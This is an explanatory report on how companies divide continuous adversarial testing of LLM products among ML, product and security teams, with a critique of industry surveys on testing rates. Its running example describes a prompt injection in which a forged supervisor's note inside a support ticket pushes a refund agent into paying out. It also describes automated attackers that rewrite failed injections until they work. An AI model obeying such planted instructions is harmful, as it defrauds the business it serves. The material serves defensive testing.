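# Who Owns Continuous Security Testing of AI Systems: Machine Learning, Product and Security Teams

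## Continuous adversarial testing and the teams involved

An adversarial test is a deliberate attack on one's own system to find out whether an outsider could get it to do something its owner forbids. Software companies have long commissioned such attacks, called penetration tests, often once a year or before a big release. Products built on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that generate text and increasingly operate other software, need them more often because their behaviour can change even when the company's own code doesn't. Continuous testing means repeating adversarial tests on a schedule or after every relevant change, before and after launch.

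Three teams in a typical company are involved in this work. The machine learning (ML) team trains, adapts, selects or serves the model. The product team, which includes engineers and product managers, builds and runs the application around it. The security team protects the company's systems in general and usually works under a chief information security officer (CISO). It is easier to discuss how they should divide the testing with a particular product in mind.

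### A support agent that can issue refunds

An online retailer might answer customer tickets with an AI agent built on a model it rents from a supplier. When a ticket arrives, the retailer's software assembles a prompt from the product team's standing instructions, the order history and the text of the ticket, in that order. The instructions tell the model to be polite, refund only orders that arrived late or damaged, and pass anything above $200 to a person. The model then either replies to the customer or calls a tool, and one of the tools pays out refunds.

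A prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text an AI system reads, so that the system follows the attacker instead of its owner. For example, an attacker opens a ticket complaining about a $150 parcel that actually arrived on time and intact. Below the complaint, the attacker adds a paragraph written like an internal note, which says that a supervisor has already approved the case and that the agent should refund it in full and close the ticket. If the model treats the note as coming from the retailer, the attacker gets the refund.

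The retailer cannot simply patch this vulnerability. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the attack with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Developers fixed that problem with queries that keep commands and data apart. An LLM has no such separation, because it predicts the next fragment of text from everything it is given, including both its instructions and the customer's ticket. David C thinks the problem may never be fully fixed. The post mainly advises using ordinary code to limit what a misled agent can do. A refund tool that checks the courier's delivery record before paying will refuse to refund the intact parcel whatever the model outputs. That check cannot settle a customer's claim that the vase inside was broken. The retailer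 wants the agent to use some judgement in such cases, and adversarial tests measure how far an attacker can sway it.

The practical importance of prompt injection is less certain than its reputation suggests. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranked it first among LLM risks in August 2026, for the third consecutive time. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP says companies work hard to hold the attack off, so few clean cases reach public databases. That explanation may be right, but the count could also be low because attackers have easier targets. Excessive agency, the risk of giving a model more permissions than its job needs, rose from sixth to third on the same list, and an agent with a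 refund tool raises that concern.

### Why a pass at launch does not last

Even if the agent resists every attack in the retailer's test set on launch day, the supplier may later change the model. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that suppliers update hosted models without always publishing a changelog, and retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, so the retailer can expect a forced move to a new model every year or so. Some changes are unannounced. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite Anthropic's account of three faults in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 while the interface that customers' software used stayed the same. In their small trial, a database function that the model wrote passed every check one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. They suspect a silent update, but with three to five runs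 per prompt, entered by hand through a web page, chance would explain the result about as well.

Changes also come from inside the company. A product manager reads complaints from customers who had to explain their problem twice, and adds a line to the prompt telling the system not to make customers repeat their story if a colleague has already approved something. The line is sensible for customer service, but it also makes the system more likely to accept the forged supervisor's note. A company that runs security checks only on code changes won't test the new prompt, because the code hasn't changed.

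A new tool has a similar effect. Letting the agent open attachments gives attackers a new place to hide instructions, and letting it change a delivery address increases the damage from a successful injection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a defence may also weaken after new documents enter the collection an application searches, and recommends treating model updates as security events. Under the rule in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), the company keeps a fixed set of regression tests, which check whether old problems have come back, and re-runs them automatically whenever the supplier or model version, the prompt templates, the search ranking or a large part of the document collection changes. That list omits new tools, which belong near the top for the refund agent.

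New attacks appear even when the product stays the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected more than 32,000 injections from live websites and tested them on agents that browse the web. The injections succeeded on a few percent of tasks when replayed word for word. An automated attacker then revised each failed injection. One program examined why the agent had resisted, another rewrote the text, and the process repeated until the attack worked or the attempts ran out. Success rose to an average of 78.79% across the agents, and to 95.41% for the most vulnerable agent. The retailer's real exposure is probably lower, because the automated attacker could inspect the agent's whole run, whereas a fraudster filing tickets sees only the reply and whether the refund arrives. Still, regression tests need a continuing supply of new attacks alongside them, because an agent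 can resist every stored attack from last year and still be vulnerable to a patient attacker.

### Why the same test can pass and then fail

LLMs usually choose their words with some randomness, and customers vary their wording too, so one run of a test is only one sample of how an agent behaves. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on simulated workplace agents, including a support agent with a refund tool very like the retailer's. In one scenario, a self-described VIP demands an urgent refund without an identity check. In another, a caller claims a manager's authority to change an email address. In a third, a genuine customer asks for a refund and should get it. After each conversation, a program inspects the refund log and fails the run if any refund went out without verification, whatever the agent told the customer.

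The researchers ran each scenario five times per model and reported pass^k, the estimated probability that all of *k* independent runs pass. For a scenario that passed *c* of *n* runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* passes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. On the support scenarios, agents passed a single run 94.6% of the time and all five runs 87.0% of the time. Across all eight areas of the benchmark, the figures were 72.2% and 59.6%. If every model failed every support scenario equally often, all five runs would pass only about 76% of the time (0.946 to the fifth power). The observed figure is higher because some pairings of model and scenario fail repeatedly while others rarely fail. None of the models is a current flagship, so the gap between one run and five matters more here than the pass rates themselves.

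If a forged note results in a refund 5 times in 100, a single test run has a 95% chance of missing the problem. If attempts are independent, an attacker who files the note twenty times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one refund.

Scoring can add its own noise when teams use a second model to judge whether an attack succeeded, as many do. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of attempts to make models produce harmful text, notes that the judge may label the same answer harmful on one occasion and harmless on another. It proposes counting an attack as successful only if several repeated evaluations all return a harmful verdict. That rule suits researchers who rank attacks by reliability, but a retailer needs nearly the opposite, since a single wrongful refund costs money. The retailer can also do without the judge where a log records what happened.

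Overall attack success rates vary less between runs than individual test results do. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran the same 60 attack cases three times and found the overall success rate fairly stable; in 27 of 30 categories, the number of successful attacks changed by at most one. If the retailer runs enough cases, it can therefore compare rates between model versions with some confidence, but a single test that flips from pass to fail is weak evidence of a change.

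### Seven tasks that need an owner

All this adds up to more than running a tool. For the refund agent, the work divides into seven tasks.

1. Choose threats. Someone decides that forged approvals and stolen identities matter more than, say, rude replies.
2. Write tests. Each one needs an attack and a definition of failure, such as a refund without a fault on record. A fixed ticket may be too easy: across all 14 models in the benchmark by Aleksandrov and colleagues, attacks on the support agent succeeded in 4.0% of runs without a live customer and 16.9% when a simulated customer took part.
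3. Run them, often enough to yield a rate, and at the right moments. For this someone has to notice that the supplier has announced a new version.
4. Triage failures, which means deciding whether a failure is real, how serious it is and who must deal with it.
5. Fix the problem, in the prompt, the refund tool, the choice of model or the refund policy.
6. Accept what remains. No fix brings the rate to zero, and a named person has to answer for the residual risk, the risk left after the protections are in place.
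7. Maintain or retire tests. When the refund limit rises to $300, some stored tests will fail for the wrong reason. Others will keep passing long after attackers have abandoned the trick they contain.

The later tasks are the easiest to forget, because a company can buy a testing tool and feel it has covered the first three.

### What each team brings

The ML team knows how a new model version differs from the old one, how much answers vary, and what a change of settings does. It controls the choice of model and the quality tests that a candidate must pass. If the company rents its model, the team cannot retrain it and depends on the supplier for deeper repairs. It usually gets credit for better answers at lower cost and for adopting new models quickly. Its members often have little security training. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025), a whitepaper from the Open Source Security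 Foundation (OpenSSF), says, based on a 2024 education survey, that data scientists and AI engineers know much less about security on average than conventional software developers.

The product team knows what the agent is for. Only its members can say offhand whether a refund for a late but undamaged parcel is fraud or a goodwill gesture the retailer allows. They control the prompt, the tools, the refund limits and the release schedule, so they are best placed to fix most failures. But they get credit for launches and for tickets closed without human help, and a stricter agent closes fewer of those tickets. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) blames the neglect of security on pressure to deploy models quickly for competitive gain. The paper does not measure this effect, but anyone who has worked to a launch date will find the claim believable.

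The security team knows how attackers work and has routines for recording weaknesses and making sure they are fixed. It controls company-wide rules and incident response, and in some companies it can delay a release. Because its success is measured by the absence of incidents, it gains little when an agent serves customers well but may be blamed when one pays out to fraudsters. Experience with older software can also mislead security staff. David C has met many security professionals with web experience who assume that prompt injection works like SQL injection, and they would presumably look for a similar fix.

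A good test of the forged note needs all three teams. The security team supplies the attack, the product team supplies the refund rule, and the ML team estimates how many runs it takes to trust the result.

### From DevSecOps to MLSecOps

Software companies have faced a version of this problem before. The DevOps movement brought developers and operations staff together to release software faster through automated pipelines, but security often remained a checkpoint at the end. DevSecOps moved security checks earlier by building them into everyday development and operation, for instance into continuous integration (CI), the automated process that builds and tests software each time someone changes it. The name took a while to settle, and a post on the Cloud Security Alliance site counted three competing versions: DevSecOps, SecDevOps and DevOpsSec. From early on, the name also helped security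 staff feel included. According to jedi.be's *Beyond the DevOps Handbook* (2020), John Willis, one of the movement's organisers, saw the turning point at the RSA security conference, where a pre-conference track called "devsecops" drew many security people who said they felt invited.

MLSecOps extends the practice to data, models and the pipelines that train and serve them. Eugene Neelou, co-founder of the AI security company Adversa AI, claims to have coined the term in 2017. The claim appears in the speaker biography in *Introducing MLSecOps*, a set of conference slides (Neelou, 2022). A blog post from the AI security company Robust Intelligence (2023) repeats it, but its author had organised a hacking competition with Neelou, so the post is hardly independent confirmation. The slides already call for "automated and repeated validation" and list problems and remedies for each of six stages,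 from planning to monitoring, but they do not assign any of the remedies to a team.

### Roles in the OpenSSF whitepaper

The OpenSSF whitepaper, published in August 2025, goes further and names people, or at least characters. Pang the Product Security Engineer sits with development teams and reviews their designs. Allison the AI/ML Engineer takes models into production, Timmy the Test Engineer writes automated tests, and Guinevere the Security Governance Lead defines what "secure enough" means for development environments and tools. A table then places most of the characters in nine stages of a model's life. Set against the seven tasks, the whitepaper's assignments look like this:

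| Task | Roles that OpenSSF places nearest to it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Choose threats | Product security engineer, solution architect, AI/ML engineer | Who decides if they disagree |
| Write tests | Test engineer, product security engineer, data scientist, developer | Who writes the attacks, as distinct from ordinary checks |
| Run tests | The AI/ML and product security engineers throughout; test and infrastructure engineers during CI | Who starts a run when a supplier changes the model |
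| Triage failures | None | The whole task |
| Fix | Product security engineer, who gets repairs into product roadmaps | Who makes the repair |
| Accept what remains | None; the governance lead comes closest | Who signs, and up to what amount |
| Maintain or retire tests | None | The whole task |

OpenSSF presents its table as a way to understand who is accountable at each stage, but every stage lists two to four roles and marks none of them as accountable. Only the product security engineer, Pang, appears in all nine stages, and OpenSSF describes Pang as not writing much code, so most tests and repairs must come from somebody else. The table omits the governance lead, and it also omits executives, whom OpenSSF leaves out on purpose to concentrate on technical roles. None of the characters is a product manager, although in the retailer's case a product manager is the person most likely to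 know how much refund fraud the business can tolerate. OpenSSF also requires a signature from "the person responsible for their security testing" before a pipeline goes live, but never identifies that person.

Some of these gaps arise because the whitepaper is mainly a guide to open-source tools and controls, and concentrates on models that a company trains for itself. The retailer's supplier does most of the data engineering and retraining, so several of the nine stages happen outside the company. The retailer's own staff may edit the prompt every week, but the scheme has no separate stage for it. The whitepaper maps threats from OWASP's 2023 list for machine learning, which does not include prompt injection. A company that adopted the scheme as written would know whom to involve in planning the refund agent, but would still have to decide who handles a test that fails after a model update.

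## How many organizations test AI systems after launch

It is hard to find out how many organisations test the security of their AI systems after launch. About a dozen surveys from 2025 and 2026 touch on AI security, but only two report how many organisations repeat their security checks on AI, and neither separates test attacks on a live product from checks before launch.

In these surveys, "testing" refers to at least four different measures. Some surveys count the organisations that have ever tested an AI system, and some count those that test before launch. Others measure coverage, the share of an organisation's AI systems that anyone tests. The fourth measure, repeated testing after launch, is the one that matters for the refund agent, and a company can score well on the others without doing any.

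Suppose the retailer paid a consultant to attack the refund agent a week before launch. The consultant found two problems, the product team fixed them, and nobody has tested the agent since. The consultant also tested the retailer's product-search assistant, but not an internal tool that summarises meetings. The retailer can truthfully say that it has red-teamed its AI (attacked it as an adversary would), checks AI before deployment, and formally tests two of its three AI systems, or 67%. Most of the surveys below would count it as well prepared, even if the supplier has replaced the model twice since the test.

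### The two surveys that ask about repetition

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of respondents said their organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them", up from 37% in 2025. The 2026 figure combines the 40% whose organisations reviewed their tools periodically and the 24% whose organisations assessed them once. According to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, the survey's 804 respondents came from 92 countries and included academics, civil society figures and public officials as well as executives.

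It is unclear how a review can be both periodic and done before deployment. Respondents may have meant that they revisit a list of approved tools every year or check each new version before rolling it out. "Tools" is also an odd word for systems a company builds itself, so the retailer's CISO might well think of the meeting summariser and forget the refund agent. Assessing security doesn't have to involve an attack either, since a questionnaire for the supplier would qualify. The 40% figure shows that many organisations revisit AI security, but it is unknown how many of them run attacks when they do.

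Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) is closer to the retailer's situation. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, commissioned a survey of 450 security practitioners, managers and executives in early 2025. It found that 66% conduct regular security assessments, including penetration tests, of products that use generative AI. This wording covers products and mentions a specific kind of test, but respondents decide what "regular" means. A retailer that hires a penetration tester every November can answer yes, even though its supplier may change the model in December. Microsoft researchers could ask follow-up questions about such answers when they interviewed companies in 2020, but a fixed questionnaire doesn't allow that.

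Cobalt also misstated its own result in a heading of the executive summary, which reads "Only one-third of respondents are conducting regular testing of their AI deployments". According to the sentence under it, one-third do *not* test regularly, and the body of the report confirms that 66% do.

### HackerOne's 28-point gap

The most detailed figures on coverage come from HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties and sells AI red teaming. In January and February 2026, it surveyed 303 security leaders at firms with at least $250 million in revenue in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and Germany. Of these firms, 94% operated more AI or machine learning systems than a year earlier, and 66% formally tested at least 61% of their AI systems. HackerOne subtracted the second figure from the first and called the result a 28-point "AI Security Gap".

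Subtracting the 66% from the 94% mixes a change with a level. The 94% counts firms whose number of AI systems grew, whether by one or by fifty, while the 66% counts firms whose testing coverage exceeds a threshold. With no change in testing, the gap would shrink to 4 points if only 70% of firms added systems next year and widen to 34 points if all of them did.

The 28% figure is defensible as a minimum, though HackerOne doesn't present it that way. If 34% of firms test 60% or less of their AI systems and only 6% failed to expand, then between 28% and 34% both expanded and fell short on testing. HackerOne's *The Expanding AI Attack Surface* defines the gap as testing 60% or less of one's AI systems, and the figure to quote is its finding that more than a third of security leaders fall into that gap.

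A coverage figure also depends on which AI systems the firm lists. Only 55% of HackerOne's respondents said their firms fully track unsanctioned AI, so a firm may test 80% of the systems on its list but a much smaller share of those in use. The list may also include systems that the firm can hardly test by attacking them. Stephens, in *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don't*, reports that 72% of respondents had AI coding assistants in production and 66% had AI features embedded in software from other suppliers. A firm could test every agent it built and none of these tools, or the reverse.

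The coverage figure doesn't measure how often firms test either. A system that a firm attacked once, two years ago, could count as formally tested. Stephens runs an offensive security consultancy, and the article is on HackerOne's site. It uses the survey to argue for continuous testing, but its evidence is about the variety of methods in use. HackerOne asked about seven: AI red teaming, automated adversarial tools, model scanning, guardrails for agents, monitoring, outside testers and bug bounties. Guardrails and monitoring are not tests in the sense used here. Bug bounties usually run after launch, so HackerOne may already have the data to roughly estimate testing on live systems.

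Stephens reports that many of these firms had formally assigned responsibility for testing AI systems by attacking them, often to a mix of internal security teams, AI or MLOps teams, and outside providers. Stephens gives no percentages and notes that attacks remained common anyway. At the retailer, three such owners could each assume that another was watching for the supplier's next model.

### Whether firms that test more suffer fewer attacks

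Among the firms in HackerOne's coverage gap, 89% of security leaders reported an AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past year, compared with 84% of all respondents. These data aren't enough to support HackerOne's conclusion that coverage reduces the likelihood of an incident.

The first problem is that chance could just about account for the whole difference. The 84% includes the firms in the gap, so it is fairer to compare those firms with the rest. About 103 of the 303 firms fall in the gap. If 89% of those and 84% of the whole sample reported something, then roughly 81% of the other 200 did. The difference is then 8 points, and with groups this small, the margin of error is also about 8 points either way.

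HackerOne also reports in its press release that firms testing at least 91% of their systems were 16% less likely to report an incident than firms with lower coverage. Its summary page gives the same figure for firms that test "most systems". The press release is presumably correct, because if "most" means the 61% threshold, the rates above imply a reduction of about 9%.

A larger sample would not settle whether testing reduces attacks, because the number of AI systems a firm runs could affect both its test coverage and the attacks it reports. HackerOne found that firms with eight to ten AI systems reported 82% more types of attack than firms with two. A firm with ten systems also has more trouble testing them all, so it would tend to show low coverage and many attacks even if testing made no difference. The number of systems could also explain HackerOne's finding that firms in the gap spend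 70% more a year on repairs than firms that test nearly everything.

The outcome measure is also a problem because it counts attacks and vulnerabilities together. If the retailer's own test shows that a forged supervisor's note produces a refund, it has a vulnerability to report, while a competitor that never tested has none to report. This biases the comparison in the opposite direction and could hide a real benefit from testing. The order of events is also unclear, because respondents described their current coverage but incidents from the past twelve months. Some may have started testing in response to an attack.

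Testing probably prevents some attacks. Showing this would require evidence such as incident records from the same firms before and after they began testing, or from a company with many similar agents that tested a random half of them.

HackerOne's headline, "89% of Organizations that Lack Testing Report More Frequent AI-Related Attacks", made the problem worse. "Lack testing" is too strong, because these firms may test up to 60% of their systems. The 89% is the share that reported at least one attack or vulnerability, not a measure of how often attacks occurred. A day later, IT Brief New Zealand's *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (2026) stated that "89% of organisations lack comprehensive testing for AI systems". The writer had apparently confused the share of poorly covered firms that had an incident with the share of all firms that are poorly covered. The article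 later gives the correct meaning and adds that two-thirds of firms test at least 61% of their systems. A reader who stops after the second paragraph would think the rate of poor coverage is more than twice what HackerOne found.

### The 6% figure for education

THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* reports that only 6% of education organisations have red-teamed their AI. The figure in its headline is 6% of "student-facing systems", which is a different quantity because one university may run dozens of systems.

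The figure comes from a survey by Kiteworks, a company that sells systems for controlling private data. Its *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025) describes the sample as 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders in 10 industries and 8 regions, almost all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. The survey ran in the last quarter of 2025. Kiteworks doesn't give the sample size for each industry, but simple arithmetic is enough to estimate the one for education.

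The 225 people are spread across ten industries, an average of 22.5 per industry. THE Journal gives four more percentages for education: 84% lack AI anomaly detection, 79% lack limits on what agents may be used for, 74% can't isolate AI systems from the network, and 68% lack a kill switch. Only certain percentages are possible in a small group, because each person's answer moves the result by several points. A group of 19 would produce all four figures, with 16, 15, 14 and 13 people respectively, and no other group of fewer than 38 could.

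The 6% is probably a single respondent. One yes in a group of 19 would round to 5%, but one yes among 16, 17 or 18 answers rounds to 6%, so one or more people probably skipped the question. A second yes would have doubled the rate, and with one yes among 17 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 29%.

Cobalt's survey also seems to include very few respondents from education. Its results for that sector are 100%, 33%, 67% and 100%, which are percentages that three respondents would produce. Cobalt still suggests that the sector overestimates its security.

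Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) draws on a larger survey from the second quarter of 2026, but it doesn't show how many organisations test their AI systems after launch. Of the 459 respondents, 4%, or about 18, work in education. The report scores organisations on 11 security controls and 19 AI governance capabilities, from kill switches to audit logs. Neither list includes adversarial testing, so an organisation could get full marks without ever having attacked its own AI.

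### Lower rates when the question names attacks

The 2025 Kiteworks report has a more reliable red-teaming figure than the one for education. Of the organisations the EU AI Act does not affect, 84% had not conducted AI red teaming, so 16% had done it at some point. Kiteworks says these organisations trail the rest by 22 to 33 percentage points on every major AI control. If that range includes red teaming, between 38% and 49% of the organisations the Act affects have done some. Kiteworks used AI to analyse the data and help write the report, and warns that this can introduce errors.

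IBM's annual study of data breaches also covers adversarial testing, but only at organisations that have had a breach. The Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations that had breaches between March 2024 and February 2025 (IBM, 2025). ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* quotes IBM's report as finding that over three-quarters did no adversarial testing on their AI models.

It is unclear which group of organisations the three-quarters figure for adversarial testing describes. In the same quotation, nearly two-thirds of *breached organisations* perform no regular audits of their AI. IBM's own announcement gives what looks like the matching figure, 34% that do perform audits, but applies it only to organisations that already had an AI governance policy, which made up 37% of the sample. If three-quarters of that same group did no adversarial testing, and organisations without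 a policy did none either, then fewer than 10% of the whole sample did any.

The next edition, introduced in IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), covers 602 breached organisations. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* compares the two years and finds that five of six AI governance controls, all but adversarial testing, became less common. Strict approval before deployment, for instance, fell from 45% to 38%. IBM draws a new sample each year, so the declines may partly reflect differences between the samples. But adversarial testing held up while the other five controls declined, so it probably isn't becoming less common.

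Other surveys report higher rates than these. The World Economic Forum's 64% is for having a process to assess tools before use, Cobalt's 66% is for regularly assessing products, and HackerOne's 66% is for coverage above a threshold. Because the three figures measure different things, their similarity is a coincidence and they don't confirm each other.

When surveys ask specifically about red teaming or adversarial testing, the share of organisations answering yes drops to between a sixth and a quarter. The samples differ, so the drop can't be attributed to wording alone. Still, much of what organisations report as assessment probably involves no adversarial testing. Any organisation that repeats adversarial tests after launch must have run at least one, so fewer than a quarter of the breached organisations in IBM's sample can be testing continuously, and the actual share is likely much smaller.

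### Surveys that measure something else

Some widely quoted figures on AI and testing do not measure how many organisations test their own AI by attacking it. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 61% of practitioners use AI in red-team work, up from 33% a year earlier. They use AI as a tool, for example to make simulated attacks more realistic or to draft repair steps from the findings, and the target may be an ordinary office network. The survey also reports that 52% run periodic reviews of how well AI performs in the organisation's defences, such as whether it spots real threats.

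The survey that Google commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is easy to misread in the same way, as evidence that nine in ten companies red-team their AI. It measured how many had tried, or planned to try, using AI for security work such as detecting intrusions. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), 48% of respondents had "tested AI capabilities in security" and another 44% planned to within a year. Google Cloud's *The State of AI Security & Governance* (2025) combines the two groups into a figure of over 90%, and lists red teaming among the tasks for which these teams are trying AI or intend to.

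The same survey, which drew 300 responses from IT and security professionals in the summer of 2025, found that security teams take the lead in protecting AI in 53% of organisations. This is some evidence that companies look to the security team first. But "protection" might mean managing access, preventing data leaks or choosing a vendor, and a security team that leads it may still leave testing to others. Security staff may also be more likely than product managers to say that security teams are in charge.

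Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026* (2026) has the largest sample, with 1,253 cybersecurity and IT professionals surveyed in early 2026. Netskope, which sells network security, supported the survey. The report prints its questions next to the results, and none concerns adversarial testing or who is responsible for it. The closest question is whether the organisation can prevent an AI agent from taking a risky action, such as deleting a code repository. Only 9% said they reliably could, but respondents could answer either way without ever having tried.

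In the same report, Cybersecurity Insiders asked respondents to predict whether their security controls would detect the sensitive content in a document after an employee had an AI rewrite it as a generic blog post. Only 8% said yes. Cybersecurity Insiders recommends that readers run this test themselves, but the 8% figure is based on respondents' predictions, not test results.

Printing the survey questions also lets readers catch mistakes. The report's text says 90% of organisations are increasing their AI security spending "this year", but the question was about the next 12 months, so 90% is the share that intend to increase it.

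Claims from HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, are harder to check. The summary of its *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) calls adversarial testing "uneven" but gives no figure, and it cites research from more than 500 security professionals. HiddenLayer's press release (2026) says the same report is based on a survey of 250 IT and security leaders.

### Who pays and who answers

Most of these sponsors sell a remedy for the problem their survey describes. HackerOne and Cobalt sell security tests. Netskope sells real-time controls on AI traffic, and the report it supported finds that few companies have them. Google financed the Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped write the questions. The SANS Institute (2026) sells security training, and its survey, which lists 14 sponsors, found a need for more training. The sponsors' interest shows in the questions they chose and in the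 headlines, though there is no sign that any of them invented data. The errors by Cobalt and HackerOne both make the problem look worse than it is in their own data.

Self-reporting, by contrast, tends to inflate the figures, because a security leader who says the company does not test its AI is admitting to a failure, quite possibly a personal one. HackerOne also surveyed only people who oversee or contribute to tracking, managing or testing AI systems. This excluded firms where nobody does any of that, so its 66% probably overstates testing at large firms in general, and it does not measure testing at small ones.

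Answers also vary with seniority. SANS asked 536 practitioners and a separate group of 57 senior leaders, in identical wording, whether their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk. Half of the leaders said yes, compared with 36% of the practitioners. With so few leaders, the 14-point difference is only just larger than chance would explain. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) found a much wider gap among 455 respondents on whether their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing security problems. Of the security leaders, 57% believed that it did, compared with 15% of practitioners.

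Leaders and practitioners in these surveys may work at different companies, so part of the disagreement could reflect real differences between employers. More likely, leaders are describing policy, while practitioners are describing what has been done recently. HackerOne surveyed only security leaders. If their engineers were less positive by the same margin as those in the SANS survey, the 66% would fall to about half.

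A narrower question would be better than any of these: when the supplier last changed the model behind your customer-facing agent, who, if anyone, re-ran the attacks before customers used the new version? Someone at the retailer could find the answer in an afternoon.

| Survey | Respondents and sponsor | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, January 2026 | 804 executives, officials, academics and others | 64% have a process for assessing AI tools before use; 40% review them periodically | That the reviews include attacks or cover live products |
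| Cobalt, early 2025 | 450 security staff and leaders; Cobalt sells penetration tests | 66% say they regularly assess products that use generative AI | How often they do so, or whether a model change triggers a test |
| HackerOne, early 2026 | 303 security leaders at large firms; HackerOne sells AI red teaming | About a third test 60% or less of their AI systems | That testing prevents attacks, or that firms repeat their tests |
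| Kiteworks, late 2025 | 225 security, IT and risk leaders; Kiteworks sells data controls | Red teaming is uncommon (16%) where the EU AI Act does not apply | Any rate for education, or for repeated testing |
| Kiteworks, spring 2026 | 459 security, compliance and technology staff; same sponsor | How many organisations have particular data and AI controls | Any rate of adversarial testing |
| IBM, 2025 | 600 breached organisations; IBM sponsored the study | Fewer than a quarter did adversarial testing, perhaps of a subset | Rates among organisations without a breach |
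| Cybersecurity Insiders, early 2026 | 1,253 security and IT staff; Netskope supported it | What security staff believe they can see and stop | Whether anyone tests, or who is responsible |
| Cloud Security Alliance, summer 2025 | 300 IT and security staff; Google paid | 53% say security teams lead AI protection | Who writes tests, runs them or acts on failures |
| SANS Institute, 2026 | 536 practitioners and 57 leaders; 14 sponsors | 61% of practitioners use AI in red-team work | Whether anyone attacks the organisation's own AI |

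## Why responsibility is often left unassigned

In interviews, people who build and protect AI systems often thought testing for attacks was someone else's job, or had never heard of it. Fewer described a company deciding not to do it. The most detailed evidence comes from studies published between 2020 and 2023, which mostly concern companies that trained their own models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover teams that rent language models, but most are about testing or responsible AI in general.

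### Interviews from around 2020

For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a developer who built models and a person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, though in some cases one person did both jobs. All 28 organisations said the security of their AI mattered to the business, but only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst worried mainly about malware and targeted phishing, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

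The paper gives two versions of its best-known figure. In the introduction, 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems. In the findings and the table beside them, the figure is 22 of 25, because three government organisations gave no usable answer. The introduction's 25 apparently either includes those three or is the number of organisations that answered, given by mistake as the number that lacked tools. Depending on what the three would have said, the true share is between 79% (22 of 28) and 89% (25 of 28), which is high in either case.

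Many of the security analysts assumed that ML libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already hardened against attack because large companies had published them. Ten of the organisations rented ML as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply "robust algorithms and platforms". The paper doesn't report how many of the ten agreed. The interviewers worked for Microsoft, which sells such a service, so the respondent may have been partly asking Microsoft to provide this.

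People also passed responsibility around inside companies. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Four of them placed responsibility for attacks on ML elsewhere. One called it a "concern of the other teams", and another thought the client was the weak point. (The paper dates the interviews to mid-2019 but says that COVID-19 forced them online, so 2020 seems likelier.)

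Many of these interviewees also mixed up attacks on models with ordinary security problems. When asked about inputs designed to mislead a model, one of them talked about where the company deployed the model and which keys it used. Someone who thinks of the problem this way will naturally assume that whoever manages the keys is dealing with it.

Seven of the 15 doubted that anyone had the motive or the ability to attack their models. This view was defensible at the time. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 24 said that someone had circumvented their AI systems. Only five described something that was clearly an attack on ML, and two of those five doubted that it was deliberate. The same view is much harder to defend for the refund agent, because the attacker's motive is money and the attack requires no skill beyond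 writing a plausible ticket.

### How the work ends up with nobody

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account of the problem in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, mostly about predictive models such as sales forecasts and image classifiers. Only one had proactively tested a model for weakness to attack. None monitored their models for attacks, and only one reported a team dedicated to the problem. Nearly half hadn't known such attacks existed.

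Responsibility was left unassigned partly because the teams rarely met. Some data scientists didn't know how their company collected or protected the data they trained on, and a data engineer didn't know what the data was for. Several interviewees had no contact with security staff. One data scientist and manager at a bank had never worked on a project with the security team, yet described that team as the first line of defence and was "not that concerned" about attacks. Mink and colleagues point out that this confidence was misplaced. The bank's clients could query its models, and a joint project might have revealed that a dishonest client could use those queries to extract data without breaking into anything.

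Isolation also made it hard to tell whose job the work was. When Mink and colleagues asked who was responsible, one interviewee named the security programmer, another the web developers, a third the security or IT staff, and a fourth the owner of the company. They worked at different companies, so their answers didn't conflict, but none of them named the people who built the model, who would have to make many of the repairs.

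Without an assigned owner, the work depended on personal conscience. One interviewee removed private information from a dataset without being asked, while others kept to their job descriptions. But people can't volunteer to fix a problem they have never heard of. One data scientist came close to security testing by promising colleagues a treat if they could break a model, but the team looked for odd inputs rather than planning an attack.

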